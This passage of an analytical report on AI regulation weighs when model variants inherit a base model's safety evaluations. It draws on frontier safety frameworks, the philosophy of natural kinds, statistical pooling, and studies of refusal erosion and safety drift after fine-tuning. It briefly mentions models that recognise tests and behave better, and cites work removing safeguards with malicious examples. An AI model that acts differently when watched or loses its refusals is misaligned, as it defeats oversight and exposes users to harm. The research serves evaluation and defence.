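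To detect such gains, Google DeepMind looks at a new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run shortened tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares each version with the last one that had a full capability assessment, so small gains can't accumulate unnoticed over several releases. The framework uses the same criteria to identify a "substantial modification", a term close to one that California's SB 53 leaves large developers to define.

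A version with the same abilities but weaker refusals wouldn't trigger a new capability assessment under these rules. Google DeepMind assesses safeguards separately, for models that reach one of its capability thresholds. For models below those thresholds, it uses upper-bound reasoning and considers them acceptable because they lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm.

OpenAI's framework adopts the Code's category directly. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it considers no update necessary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" or one whose capabilities haven't materially changed. The Code has an exception similar to the second, but its wording also mentions the model's tendencies and what the model has access to. Read literally, OpenAI's version could exempt a model that had become more deceptive but not more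 capable, although a separate rule requires a new report if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk.

When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run "lighter-touch" tests to see whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. The company was already dividing its tests this way in 2025, when the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described a plan to combine cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent but more rigorous "Deep Dives".

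Anthropic now relies less on fixed triggers for testing and more on judgement. Its original policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute during training, and every three months to monitor fine-tuning. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company replaced these requirements in 2024 with routine checks of whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment.

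The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits the company to a risk report every three to six months that covers all its public models. Between reports, the company publishes a separate risk analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. System cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests, still accompany new releases.

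The same reasoning can cover smaller models released alongside a large one. Campos gave the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of size, and releasing them together. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for those two under the Code. The smaller models may come from different pre-training runs, which would make them separate models under the lifecycle rule, so evidence can carry over even between models that don't share a base.

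Size alone doesn't justify this inference. A small model trained heavily on code could be better at finding software flaws than a larger general-purpose one. The company still needs to run the benchmarks for each risk and check that the smaller model's safeguards work as well as the larger one's.

### Unknown differences and self-assessment

The Code's test depends heavily on what the provider knows, so it has the same weakness as duties that apply only to people who knowingly alter safeguards. A provider that runs only capability benchmarks could truthfully report that it knows of no change in refusals.

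Defenders can point out that the test also refers to "reasonable grounds". A company that knows fine-tuning can disturb refusals has a reason to check them, and the chapter requires a safety margin for uncertainty about differences as well as for benchmark scores. This is a fair reply, but providers could still dispute what they should have suspected. As with modifiers, requiring a short refusal test would be simpler, and it would cost little compared with the outside testing the provider can skip.

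Such a test wouldn't reveal every change in behaviour. The risk that people lose control of a model depends partly on whether it tends to deceive them or resist correction, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Similar benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence that two versions pose a similar risk of loss of control than that they pose a similar biological weapons risk.

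A second objection is that providers assess themselves. They choose the reference, the benchmarks and the margin, and decide which differences are material. If they conclude that a version is similar enough, they no longer need independent evaluators, who might have disagreed, and don't have to publish a summary. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, makes the related criticism that the company's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

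The AI Office has some oversight, because it receives the provider's justification and at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. But it may receive these after the model's release, since a provider it considers to be acting in good faith can release a model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risk is acceptable, but the detailed justification for treating the version as similar goes in the full report.

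The AI Office may also lack the staff to check every claim. When the chapter appeared, the independent experts who led its drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Skilled outside evaluators are scarce too, which is a good reason to have them focus on the most capable models instead of repeating the same tests on every minor update. The AI Office could still save most of the evaluators' time if it picked a few exempted versions at random each year and had independent evaluators test them in full.

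## What philosophy of classification says about multiplying categories

A developer that uses test results from Base A as evidence about its coding version assumes that the two models belong together in a way that matters for the test. Philosophers of science have long studied when such an assumption is justified. They call a grouping that supports inferences from some members to others a "natural kind". Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) explains that "natural" here means "not arbitrary" rather than "not artificial", so the term can apply to man-made things.

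The most widely accepted test is projectibility. A category is projectible if knowing that something belongs to it lets you infer other facts about that thing. A chemist who knows that a sample is beryllium can infer that it melts at 1,560 K. You can't infer much else about an object from knowing that it has a mass of one kilogram, and you can infer nothing about an element's properties from knowing that its English name starts with "b".

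A classification can fail this test by being too fine or too coarse. If any difference is enough to separate two things, each category has one member, and findings about that member apply to nothing else. If a shared origin is always enough to group things, the members may differ so much that few predictions hold for all of them.

### What holds a category together

For several decades, the most common view among philosophers was essentialism, which holds that each kind has a set of properties that all and only its members have. In the strict version, these properties are internal and microscopic, and no member could lack them. Electrons fit this view well, since anything with a certain mass, charge and spin is an electron, but biologists have found no such set of traits for species. Some essentialists conclude that species aren't kinds. Others accept descent from a particular lineage as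 the essence, even though descent is a relation to ancestors rather than an internal property.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists two further conditions that some philosophers place on natural kinds. Kinds should form a hierarchy, so that two of them overlap only if one contains the other, and no kind should change smoothly into another. For example, chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom can be in between. Khalidi objects that essentialism would exclude the vast majority of the categories scientists use.

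Richard Boyd proposed a looser account in 1989, in which a kind is a "homeostatic property cluster", a group of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, give the example of dogs, which tend to have four legs, two eyes and one mouth because they share ancestors, develop similarly and live in similar conditions. A member doesn't need every property in the cluster, so a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson defends the account for medicine. The bodily process behind a disease explains why its symptoms, response to treatment and likely course go together, so a doctor who identifies the disease can predict the rest.

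The account has trouble with cases in both physics and biology. An electron has no inner mechanism that produces its properties. In biology, several mechanisms can produce the same kind. Chromosomes determine sex in humans, for example, but temperature often does so in reptiles. Khalidi therefore drops the requirement of a single mechanism but still explains kinds in terms of causes. He describes them as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties that cause many others. Atomic number comes close, since it causes many of an element's other properties, although some also depend on atomic weight.

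Ereshefsky and Reydon think even similarity is too strict a requirement. A caterpillar and a butterfly can belong to the same species, and biologists need to record such regular differences between its members. Other categories, such as predators, depend on what their members do. Spiders and sharks can both be predators, but predators may have too little else in common to form one of Boyd's clusters.

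### Categories for a purpose

In *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, Magnus (2012) argues that a category is a natural kind for a field of enquiry if it is part of a classification that lets scientists predict and explain what happens in that field, and if they could not do so without that category. The second condition excludes categories that add nothing, such as "unicorn" in biology, which would neither spoil nor improve any predictions. Because several classifications may work fairly well, he also allows for degrees, so a category is more natural the more scientists lose by ignoring it. Kinds are relative to a field, so water is a natural kind for chemistry but not for cryptography.

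Ereshefsky and Reydon assess whole systems of classification, which they call classificatory programmes. Each programme has sorting principles, which assign things to categories, and motivating principles, which explain why anyone wants those categories. Its categories are natural kinds if the programme passes three tests:

1. The sorting principles serve the programme's aims.
2. Observations could show that its principles are wrong.
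3. It does at least as well as its rivals at producing new classifications that succeed when scientists check them.

Quinarianism, a nineteenth-century system, is an example of a failed programme. Its supporters arranged animals in nested circles of five, but naturalists never found the predicted groups, and classifications based on ancestry did better. The third test compares a programme with its alternatives, so scientists may keep a flawed programme until they have a better one.

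The aims discussed so far are prediction, explanation and stable classification. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, argues that practical, ethical and political aims can also help decide where a kind's boundaries are. The Alabama sturgeon, a fish, was protected as critically endangered after biologists recognised it as a separate species rather than a population of a larger one. Brigandt considers their wish to conserve it a legitimate part of that decision. Conservation can also favour broader categories, because treating every population as its own species would create more small, vulnerable groups than anyone could protect.

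Khalidi has opposed this view, arguing that such aims can distract scientists from real causal patterns. The history of major depression shows why he might worry. Brigandt describes how psychiatrists loosened its definition after the 1970s, partly to establish psychiatry as a medical specialty, and how drug companies benefited from a broader category for which they could seek approval. Brigandt replies that some aims are illegitimate and that people should state and defend the ones they use. This is a good reply because a classification is harder to criticise when its practical aims are undeclared. The later *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) also accepts practical functions, provided that the classification actually achieves them.

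### When a mechanism justifies a split

*Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) examines the common assumption that scientists should split a category when they discover that it depends on two separate mechanisms. Its main example is the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could learn new skills but couldn't retain new facts or events. His case and later studies persuaded researchers that memory for skills and memory for facts depend on different mechanisms and are different kinds of memory.

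Separate mechanisms aren't always enough to justify splitting a category. Either of a person's kidneys can fail while the other keeps working, but they do the same job in the same way, so nobody distinguishes two kinds of filtering. Biologists kept "mouse" as a category after learning how many separate mechanisms a mouse contains. Craver argues that a split also requires the mechanisms to differ in how they interact with their surroundings or in how they arose. The two kinds of memory differ in both respects. People acquire skills by doing things, and skill memory appeared earlier in evolution.

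Examining the mechanisms more closely may not settle whether to split a category. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

### Descent and similarity in biology

Biologists have argued over whether to group organisms by ancestry or by resemblance. Pheneticists, who used resemblance, recorded many traits, plotted each organism as a point on a graph with one dimension per trait, and treated the densest clusters as species. Cladists use ancestry, and each of their groups must include all the descendants of a common ancestor. "Fish" is not such a group because it leaves out the land animals that descend from fish.

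Phenetics, which classifies organisms by similarity, and cladistics, which classifies them by ancestry, can produce different groups. When a population separates from its parent species, the two may look alike for a long time, so a pheneticist sees one group where a cladist sees two branches. A cladist may also group animals that look different. A whale looks more like a fish than like a mouse, but its ancestry makes it a mammal, like the mouse.

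The cladists largely won. According to Ereshefsky and Reydon, the pheneticists wanted a classification free of theory, but their method couldn't provide one, because any two organisms have indefinitely many similarities and choosing which ones to count requires a theory. Cladism also suited the main aim of modern taxonomy, which is to identify the branches of the tree of life. Someone with another aim could reasonably choose a different method.

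Microbiologists classify microbes by both genetic and observable similarities. They use a marker gene to build a family tree, then usually require about 70% similarity in a test of the whole DNA before they place microbes in one species, and finally compare as many observable traits as they can. They use 70% because genetic and observable similarities tend to coincide at about that level, not because the figure follows from a theory.

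### The argument against multiplying categories

The case against creating a category for every difference combines points from Khalidi and Magnus, though neither sets it out in this form:

1. A category is useful to the extent that findings about some members hold for the rest.
2. Splitting a category leaves fewer members in each part, so each finding covers fewer cases and rests on fewer observations.
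3. A split makes up for this loss only if it separates members that differ in something people want to predict, explain or control.
4. Many differences have no bearing on any of these.

It follows that a difference between two things isn't enough to justify separate categories. Whoever proposes a split needs to show what it improves.

Astronomers could replace "planet" with two narrower categories, one for giants such as Jupiter and Neptune and one for small, rocky planets such as Mars and Earth. Magnus points out that they would then lose a common explanation for why Mars and Neptune both have Trojan asteroids, which share a planet's orbit and stay near certain stable points ahead of or behind the planet. Both planets can have them because each is the dominant mass in its orbit, whatever it is made of.

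With malaria, by contrast, Magnus argues that health researchers need the finer categories, because a single category for mosquitoes that look alike would hide a difference that affects who falls ill. *Anopheles gambiae*, the main carrier of the disease in Africa, belongs to a group of seven mosquito species that look identical but differ in their genes, behaviour and habitats. Only some *Anopheles* species can carry malaria.

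### The pluralist reply

The philosopher John Dupré claims that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world" (quoted in *Promiscuous Realism*, Wilson's critique of his position). These classifications can cut across one another. Gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, but botanists place them outside the lily genus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupré considers both groupings legitimate because each reflects real features of the plants and serves a different interest.

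In a reply also called *Promiscuous Realism*, Dupré (1996) acknowledged that evolution, ecology and physical form are connected, but saw no good reason to expect all three to produce the same groups. His point answers critics who may suspect that such variety exists only because biology is unfinished.

His view challenges the second premise, which assumes that the narrower categories replace the broader one. People can keep the broad category and add finer ones without losing anything they already knew. Chemists, for example, distinguish uranium-235 from uranium-238 and still make generalisations about uranium. Khalidi makes the related point that a large number of kinds is no reason to doubt that each is real.

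But this doesn't make every classification equally good. Ereshefsky and Reydon reject Dupré's claim that "fish", in the everyday sense that includes whales, is as legitimate a category as "mammal". They think the two categories compete and that "mammal" belongs to the more successful programme. They are right if both categories are supposed to describe ancestry, but their argument is less convincing for someone who wants to know which animals live in the sea.

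The argument against multiplying categories is therefore still a reason not to replace a useful broad category with narrow ones, or add categories that improve no prediction and serve no other purpose. Even harmless categories take work to maintain, and people who compare enough small groups will find some that differ only by chance. But the argument gives no reason to insist on a single classification.

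### Applying the theories to variants

These philosophers developed their accounts for things such as species, elements and diseases. The comparisons with AI models that follow extend those accounts and are not the philosophers' own views.

Essentialism doesn't help much with classifying model variants. The only internal property that fully determines a model is its exact set of weights. If that were its essence, every modification would produce a new kind containing only identical copies. Fine-tuning also changes a model in small steps, so there is no gap between variants like the one between chlorine and argon. And a model merged from two base models doesn't fit a hierarchy in which each model has one parent.

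Boyd's account fits a family of variants better. The shared pre-training run is a common cause that explains why Base A's variants know many of the same things. It doesn't explain their refusals nearly as well, because these come mostly from later training. This resembles the case of H.M., because knowledge and refusal have different origins, do different things and can fail separately. By Craver's reasoning, evaluators should treat them as different properties.

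Once evaluators separate these properties, they can also group models differently for each. A variant of Base A whose refusals have been removed belongs with Base A's other variants when evaluators are assessing its knowledge of chemistry, but with similarly altered variants of other bases when they are assessing whether it will share that knowledge with a criminal. Models without refusals are grouped by what they do, as predators are, and may have little else in common. Evaluators need both groupings, as a pluralist about classification would expect.

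The number of categories stays manageable if evaluators use each classification separately. If they sort variants by four methods of modification, five intended domains and three levels of safeguard, they have 12 categories. If they instead create a category for every combination, such as quantised medical models with weak refusals, they have 60. With 1,000 test prompts, they could test each combination with an average of about 17 prompts, but each safeguard level with about 333. One answer can also count in all three classifications.

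Ereshefsky and Reydon's first test can be used to check whether a legal grouping suits its aim. The EU lifecycle rule passes if the aim is to keep one company responsible, but not if the aim is to predict how each version behaves. The one-third compute threshold does worse because it can miss the significant changes it is meant to find.

The threshold is a round number, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. Microbiologists' 70% threshold is no less arbitrary in theory, but they can defend it by comparing it with the traits of real microbes. The Commission could do the same by testing models modified with different amounts of compute and checking at what level large changes become common. If there is no such level, the Commission would have a good reason to stop using compute for this purpose. Under the comparative test, regulators can keep this rule until someone has a better one that is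 practical to apply.

Regulators can also draw a line between models that differ only by degree. Brigandt accepts such lines in psychiatry, where traits vary gradually but doctors need to decide whom to treat. The example of depression suggests asking who benefits from a broad category, particularly when providers decide for themselves which versions count as similar.

Evaluators need to know which test results hold across a family of variants, not whether the family is a natural kind. The philosopher David Ludwig, whom Brigandt cites, thinks calling a category a natural kind adds nothing once people know how its properties are related.

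The biologists' dispute suggests using descent to find models that might share a property, then testing whether they do. "Overall similarity" is as poorly defined for models as it is for organisms, so evaluators have to specify the risk first and choose tests that bear on it. A model distilled from a teacher outside its own family may also resemble that teacher, so descent shouldn't be the only way to find candidates.

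### Ten variants and 1,000 prompts

A numerical example shows what evaluators gain and lose by grouping. Suppose they have ten variants of Base A and can run 1,000 test prompts, or 100 per variant. Nine variants give unsafe answers 2% of the time, and the tenth does so 20% of the time. If the results match these rates exactly, the evaluators see 2 unsafe answers from each of the nine and 20 from the tenth, or 38 in total.

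If the evaluators pool the results, they get an unsafe rate of 3.8%. The standard error is √(0.038 × 0.962 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 2.6% to 5.0%. None of the ten variants has a rate in that range. Testing 10,000 prompts wouldn't fix this, because it would only reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points and make the evaluators more confident in a figure that describes none of the models.

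If they keep the results separate, the standard error is about 1.4 points for each of the nine and 4 points for the tenth. These estimates are much less precise, but the tenth is still clearly an outlier, because the gap of 18 points is more than four times its own standard error.

Separate results can also mislead, because small samples produce differences that aren't real. The nine ordinary variants won't all give exactly 2 unsafe answers, and a ranking based on their counts would mostly reflect luck. There is about a 37% chance that at least one gives 5 or more, which would make it look at least two and a half times as unsafe as it is.

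The problem gets worse as the number of variants grows. With 100 variants and the same 1,000 prompts, each variant gets only 10. A variant with a true unsafe-answer rate of 20% then has about an 11% chance of giving no unsafe answers, while about 18 of the 99 ordinary variants would give at least one. The dangerous model would be hard to pick out, even though the evaluators had tested every model separately.

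### Partial pooling

Statisticians often use a middle course called partial pooling. They estimate each variant's rate from its own results and from the average of its group, and give its own results more weight when there are more of them:

estimate = w × (variant's own rate) + (1 − w) × (group's rate)

w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of prompts the variant was tested on, and k is the number of prompts that the group average is worth as evidence. The more alike the variants are, the larger k is and the more weight the group average gets.

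One simple way to estimate k is to divide the variance of single answers within a variant by the variance of the true rates between variants. In the example, the variance within a variant averages about 0.034. The ten observed rates have a variance of about 0.0032, and subtracting the roughly 0.0003 due to sampling noise leaves 0.0029 for the true rates. Dividing 0.034 by 0.0029 gives a k of about 12, so w is 100 ÷ 112, or 0.89.

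| Method | Estimate for each of the nine | Estimate for the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| No pooling | 2% | 20% |
| Partial pooling | 2.2% | 18.3% |

With 100 prompts each, partial pooling changes the separate estimates only slightly. The change is larger when a variant has had little testing. If an eleventh variant gives 2 unsafe answers to 10 prompts, its own rate is 20%, but the partially pooled estimate is about 11%. If nobody has tested it, the estimate is the group's 3.8%. If all ten original variants had scored about 2%, k would have been very large and the method would have amounted to full pooling. Evaluators therefore don't have to decide in advance how alike the variants are, because the results determine how much the other variants affect each estimate.

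The method also works with several classifications at once. A statistical model can include separate adjustments for the base model, the type of modification and the intended use, so that the estimate for a quantised medical variant draws partly on evidence from each of its groups. This gives evaluators much of the benefit of cross-cutting categories without testing every combination separately.

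But partial pooling assumes that, before testing, evaluators have no reason to expect one member of a group to differ from the rest. If a maker announces that it removed a model's refusals, 3.8% is a bad first guess for that model. Simple versions also assume that the true rates spread fairly smoothly around the average, which poorly describes a group of nine similar models and one very different one. They always pull the estimate for a dangerous outlier towards the safer majority. Evaluators should therefore put models with known changes to their safeguards in a separate group before calculating any averages, and check each variant's unadjusted result before approving it.

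## Whether a base model's safety results hold for its variants

The more alike a base model's variants are, the more evaluators can rely on results from the group. To see how alike variants are in practice, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) studied the safety behaviour of 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. Their sample included widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, controlled adaptations of open models, and the base models for both. They ran general safety benchmarks and tests specific to the models' fields.

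All the fine-tuning was benign, meaning it had a harmless purpose, but measured safety still changed substantially. Models often improved on some tests and got worse on others. Researchers call these changes safety drift, whether safety improves or declines.

Khan and colleagues' results show that the effect of fine-tuning on safety varies too much for an evaluator to test Base A once and subtract the same margin for each variant. A variant's good score on one safety test is also weak evidence of how it will do on another. Khan and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to retest fine-tuned models in the settings where people will use them.

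### Medical models and their bases

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient someone else's medication. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. On average, the models broke at least one principle in 54.4% of cases. Nakao and Takemoto also wrote a harmless version of every instruction, because a robot that refuses everything would break few rules but be useless.

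Fourteen of the models were medical fine-tunes. Nakao and Takemoto paired each with its general-purpose counterpart and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will behave more ethically than the model it came from. But the two models in a pair may still have behaved differently. Improvements in some pairs can cancel out declines in others, and 14 pairs may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

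In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) examined one pair of models, Qwen3-8B and a medical fine-tune of it. They wrote each of 240 clinical cases twice, once in a clean, orderly form and once with a complication, such as irrelevant detail or emotional language. In one group of 40 cases, the patient contradicted the clinical findings, for example by denying that they drank when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol.

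Shen and colleagues measured how often each model abandoned a judgement it had made correctly on the clean version of a case. When patients contradicted the findings, Qwen3-8B abandoned its correct judgement in 27.3% of cases and its medically fine-tuned variant in 50.0%. In cases about which problem was most urgent, the rates were 21.1% and 29.4%. The medical training seems to have made the model more likely to abandon a correct judgement.

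The samples are small, though. The contradiction figures come from 9 reversals in 33 cases for one model and 14 in 28 for the other. If the two sets of cases were independent, the gap of about 23 percentage points would have a standard error of about 12 points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Shen and colleagues' significance tests for these reversals compare each model's answers with and without the contradiction, and don't test whether the two models differ.

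All seven models in the study did well on the clean cases, with no significant difference in how accurately they judged urgency. A hospital that tested the medical variant only on clean exam questions could easily have missed the problem.

Fine-tuning on medical data can also affect behaviour unrelated to medicine. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes experiments with several methods of choosing training data. Fine-tuning on medical exam questions raised exam scores, but with every standard method the model became less truthful on a general test. In another experiment, with different data, fine-tuning improved the behaviour that the researchers were checking for damage.

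### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Researchers have found the most consistent decline in refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made the problem widely known. In its experiments, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo both gave more harmful answers on average after being trained on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

Later experiments mostly agree. In *SafeGene* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning across five model families raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%, and *SafeTune* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 fine-tuned models refused less than the models they came from. Choudhari and Singh found a much steeper decline in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*. When they trained open models with up to 8 billion parameters for customer support, strong refusals could fall from 42.6% of responses to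 single digits.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked how reliable such measurements are. They trained two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, separately on equal amounts of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They made five passes through the data, saved a copy of the model after each pass, and repeated every run with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. This produced 100 saved models, and a follow-up experiment brought the total to 150. They gave each model 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

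Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests fulfilled for every combination of base model and dataset. But models trained in the same way on the same data could differ noticeably. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the 440 requests, a difference of about 40, depending only on the seed and on chance in generating the answers.

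In a bell-shaped distribution, the highest and lowest of five values differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. A second hospital that followed the first one's recipe exactly could easily get a model several points safer or less safe. This was the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues found, so the usual difference would be smaller.

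Testing the same file twice can also give different results, because a model's choice of words is normally partly random. Fraser and colleagues ran the requests five times on single models and found that the scores varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, increased the average share of requests that the Llama models fulfilled but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. An evaluator who tested the base at one temperature and the variant at another could therefore report a drift that came from the settings.

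In a follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues tested whether the training process itself made the models less safe. They had the Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than the models trained on the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than the base model. This suggests that most of the added harm comes from new content or formatting in the data. Two variants can therefore differ greatly in safety even when they share a base model, a training method and a set of questions.

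### When benchmarks and judges disagree

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models for tasks with checkable answers and selected the versions that did best on the task, as a practical developer would. They then put 1,840 harmful requests to each model. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated judge, Llama Guard 3, considered harmful:

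| Model | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Trained on school maths problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Trained on science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Trained on multiple-choice science questions | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Trained on yes/no questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Accuracy on the task rose in all 16 cases. The share of harmful answers rose in 11 and fell in 5, though some of the changes were tiny. One rise, from 6.8% to 7.0%, amounts to about four answers.

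The two largest increases are probably artefacts of the labelling. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these labels reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of safety. They found similar problems with the yes/no training. When the four results for Qwen models trained on these two formats are excluded, the share of harmful replies rose in eight cases and fell in four.

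Even when answers were coherent, the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. After training on maths problems, the larger Llama model seemed much safer than its base on one set of requests and less safe on another. The choice of judge mattered too. Between the first and fifth training passes through the Alpaca dataset, the smaller Llama model gave fewer answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, but it complied with more requests according to a second judge, which checked only for compliance.

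The two judges can both be right, because a model can comply with a request without producing anything harmful. Fraser and colleagues describe a request for hate speech to which one model gave a compliant but essentially innocuous reply, while another produced something highly toxic. Someone worried about weapons would want to know whether an answer contained usable instructions, while a company running a public chatbot might care more about whether it was abusive.

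A reassuring score can be just as misleading. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-32B quantised to four bits. It reversed only 5.3% of its correct judgements when patients contradicted the findings, compared with 27.3% for GPT-5. But when the cases contained irrelevant detail, it picked out very little of the useful information. Shen and colleagues argue that it looked stable because it took in too little information to revise its judgements. They compared it with Qwen3-Max, a different model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from quantisation. But the result is a good reason to check that the hobbyist's copy of Base A still works properly before trusting its safety scores.

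### Other languages and human readers

The language of the test can also determine whether evaluators notice a change. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, and tested it on 291 harmful requests in each language. An automated judge flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before training and 17.9% afterwards, but it detected no change in English. The Korean figure rose by about as much when the training data contained no Korean.

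*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports similar differences in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. In some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with four times as many harmful requests as before fine-tuning. If the hospital group serves patients in several languages, it can't rely on English tests of either Base A or its own variant.

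Nikkumbh and colleagues also checked the judge against four people who read Korean, who marked answers from Tiny Aya without knowing which came from the fine-tuned version. Three of them, all native speakers from outside the team, found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, smaller than the judge's 14.1 for the same training run.

The fourth reader, one of the authors, found no significant increase. In one set of 94 requests, this reader marked 1 answer unsafe before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. In another set of 145, the counts were 5 and 11. Both counts rose, so the samples may have been too small to show a significant difference. Results for a second model, Granite, were more mixed, and two of the four readers found an increase.

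The automated judge may have been responding partly to a change in style. It also flagged more of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmless requests after the model was fine-tuned, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. If the same bias affected the results for harmful requests, the real rise there would be about 7 points instead of nearly 13. Tiny Aya probably did become less safe in Korean, but by less than the automated score indicated.

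Human checking doesn't have to take much work. For the reader who estimated a rise of 6 points, almost all of the difference came from 53 requests on which the judge gave the base and the variant different verdicts. Evaluators could have people read the answers to such requests first, along with a random sample of the rest in case the judge made the same mistake about both models.

### Repairs don't remove the need to test

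Makers of variants can try to preserve the base's safety behaviour during or after fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed several copies of 47 of the base model's refusals into the training data, which reduced the rise in Korean but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The method in *SafeGene* adds a reusable adapter after fine-tuning. It lowered the average attack success rate from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the original 32.2%, with almost no change in accuracy on the models' tasks.

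Other repairs work less consistently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts fine-tuning updates that seem likely to disturb a model's safety training. On the Llama models, it generally reduced harmful answers at some loss of accuracy. But on the larger Qwen model trained on science questions with reasoning, the most accurate repaired version gave harmful answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% without the repair. So a regulator shouldn't treat the use of a known repair method as proof that the base model's safety results still hold.

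### Whether capabilities persist

The argument for grouping models by base depends mainly on capabilities, for which there is little direct evidence. Most of these experiments measured refusals, harmful answers or clinical judgement, not how much a base model and its variants could help someone make a weapon. Tools such as *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* now let evaluators measure a model's dangerous knowledge separately from its safeguards. Measuring a base model and a varied sample of its fine-tunes this way would provide much of the missing evidence.

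The indirect evidence suggests that models usually keep their abilities when they lose their refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who removed models' safeguards with 100 malicious examples while preserving their other capabilities. Harmless fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In the image generators tested for *SPQR* (2025), picture quality often stayed the same or improved while harmful behaviour returned. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that unsafe behaviour may likewise become accessible again in programming assistants that remain just as useful.

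Fine-tuning can also reduce ability. Tiny Aya's average score on the kind of instructions it was trained to follow fell from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7. The Qwen models that answered with single letters appeared to lose more, but they may have kept their knowledge, and a different prompt or a little more training might have made it accessible again. An evaluator who has found dangerous knowledge in Base A should want strong evidence before concluding that a variant no longer has it.

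Gains are harder to interpret. On the multiple-choice science questions, the smaller Llama model got 19.3% right before fine-tuning and 68.6% afterwards. Most questions had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The base model was probably failing to answer in the required format, and much of the apparent gain may come from learning that format rather than from new knowledge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format may have led them to underestimate some models.

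If Base A fails a test of dangerous capabilities because it answers in the wrong format or refuses the task, a variant with the same underlying knowledge may later succeed. A finding that a base model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore less likely to hold for its variants than a finding that it has one, unless the negative finding comes from the kind of worst-case test described earlier.

### From small open models to frontier models

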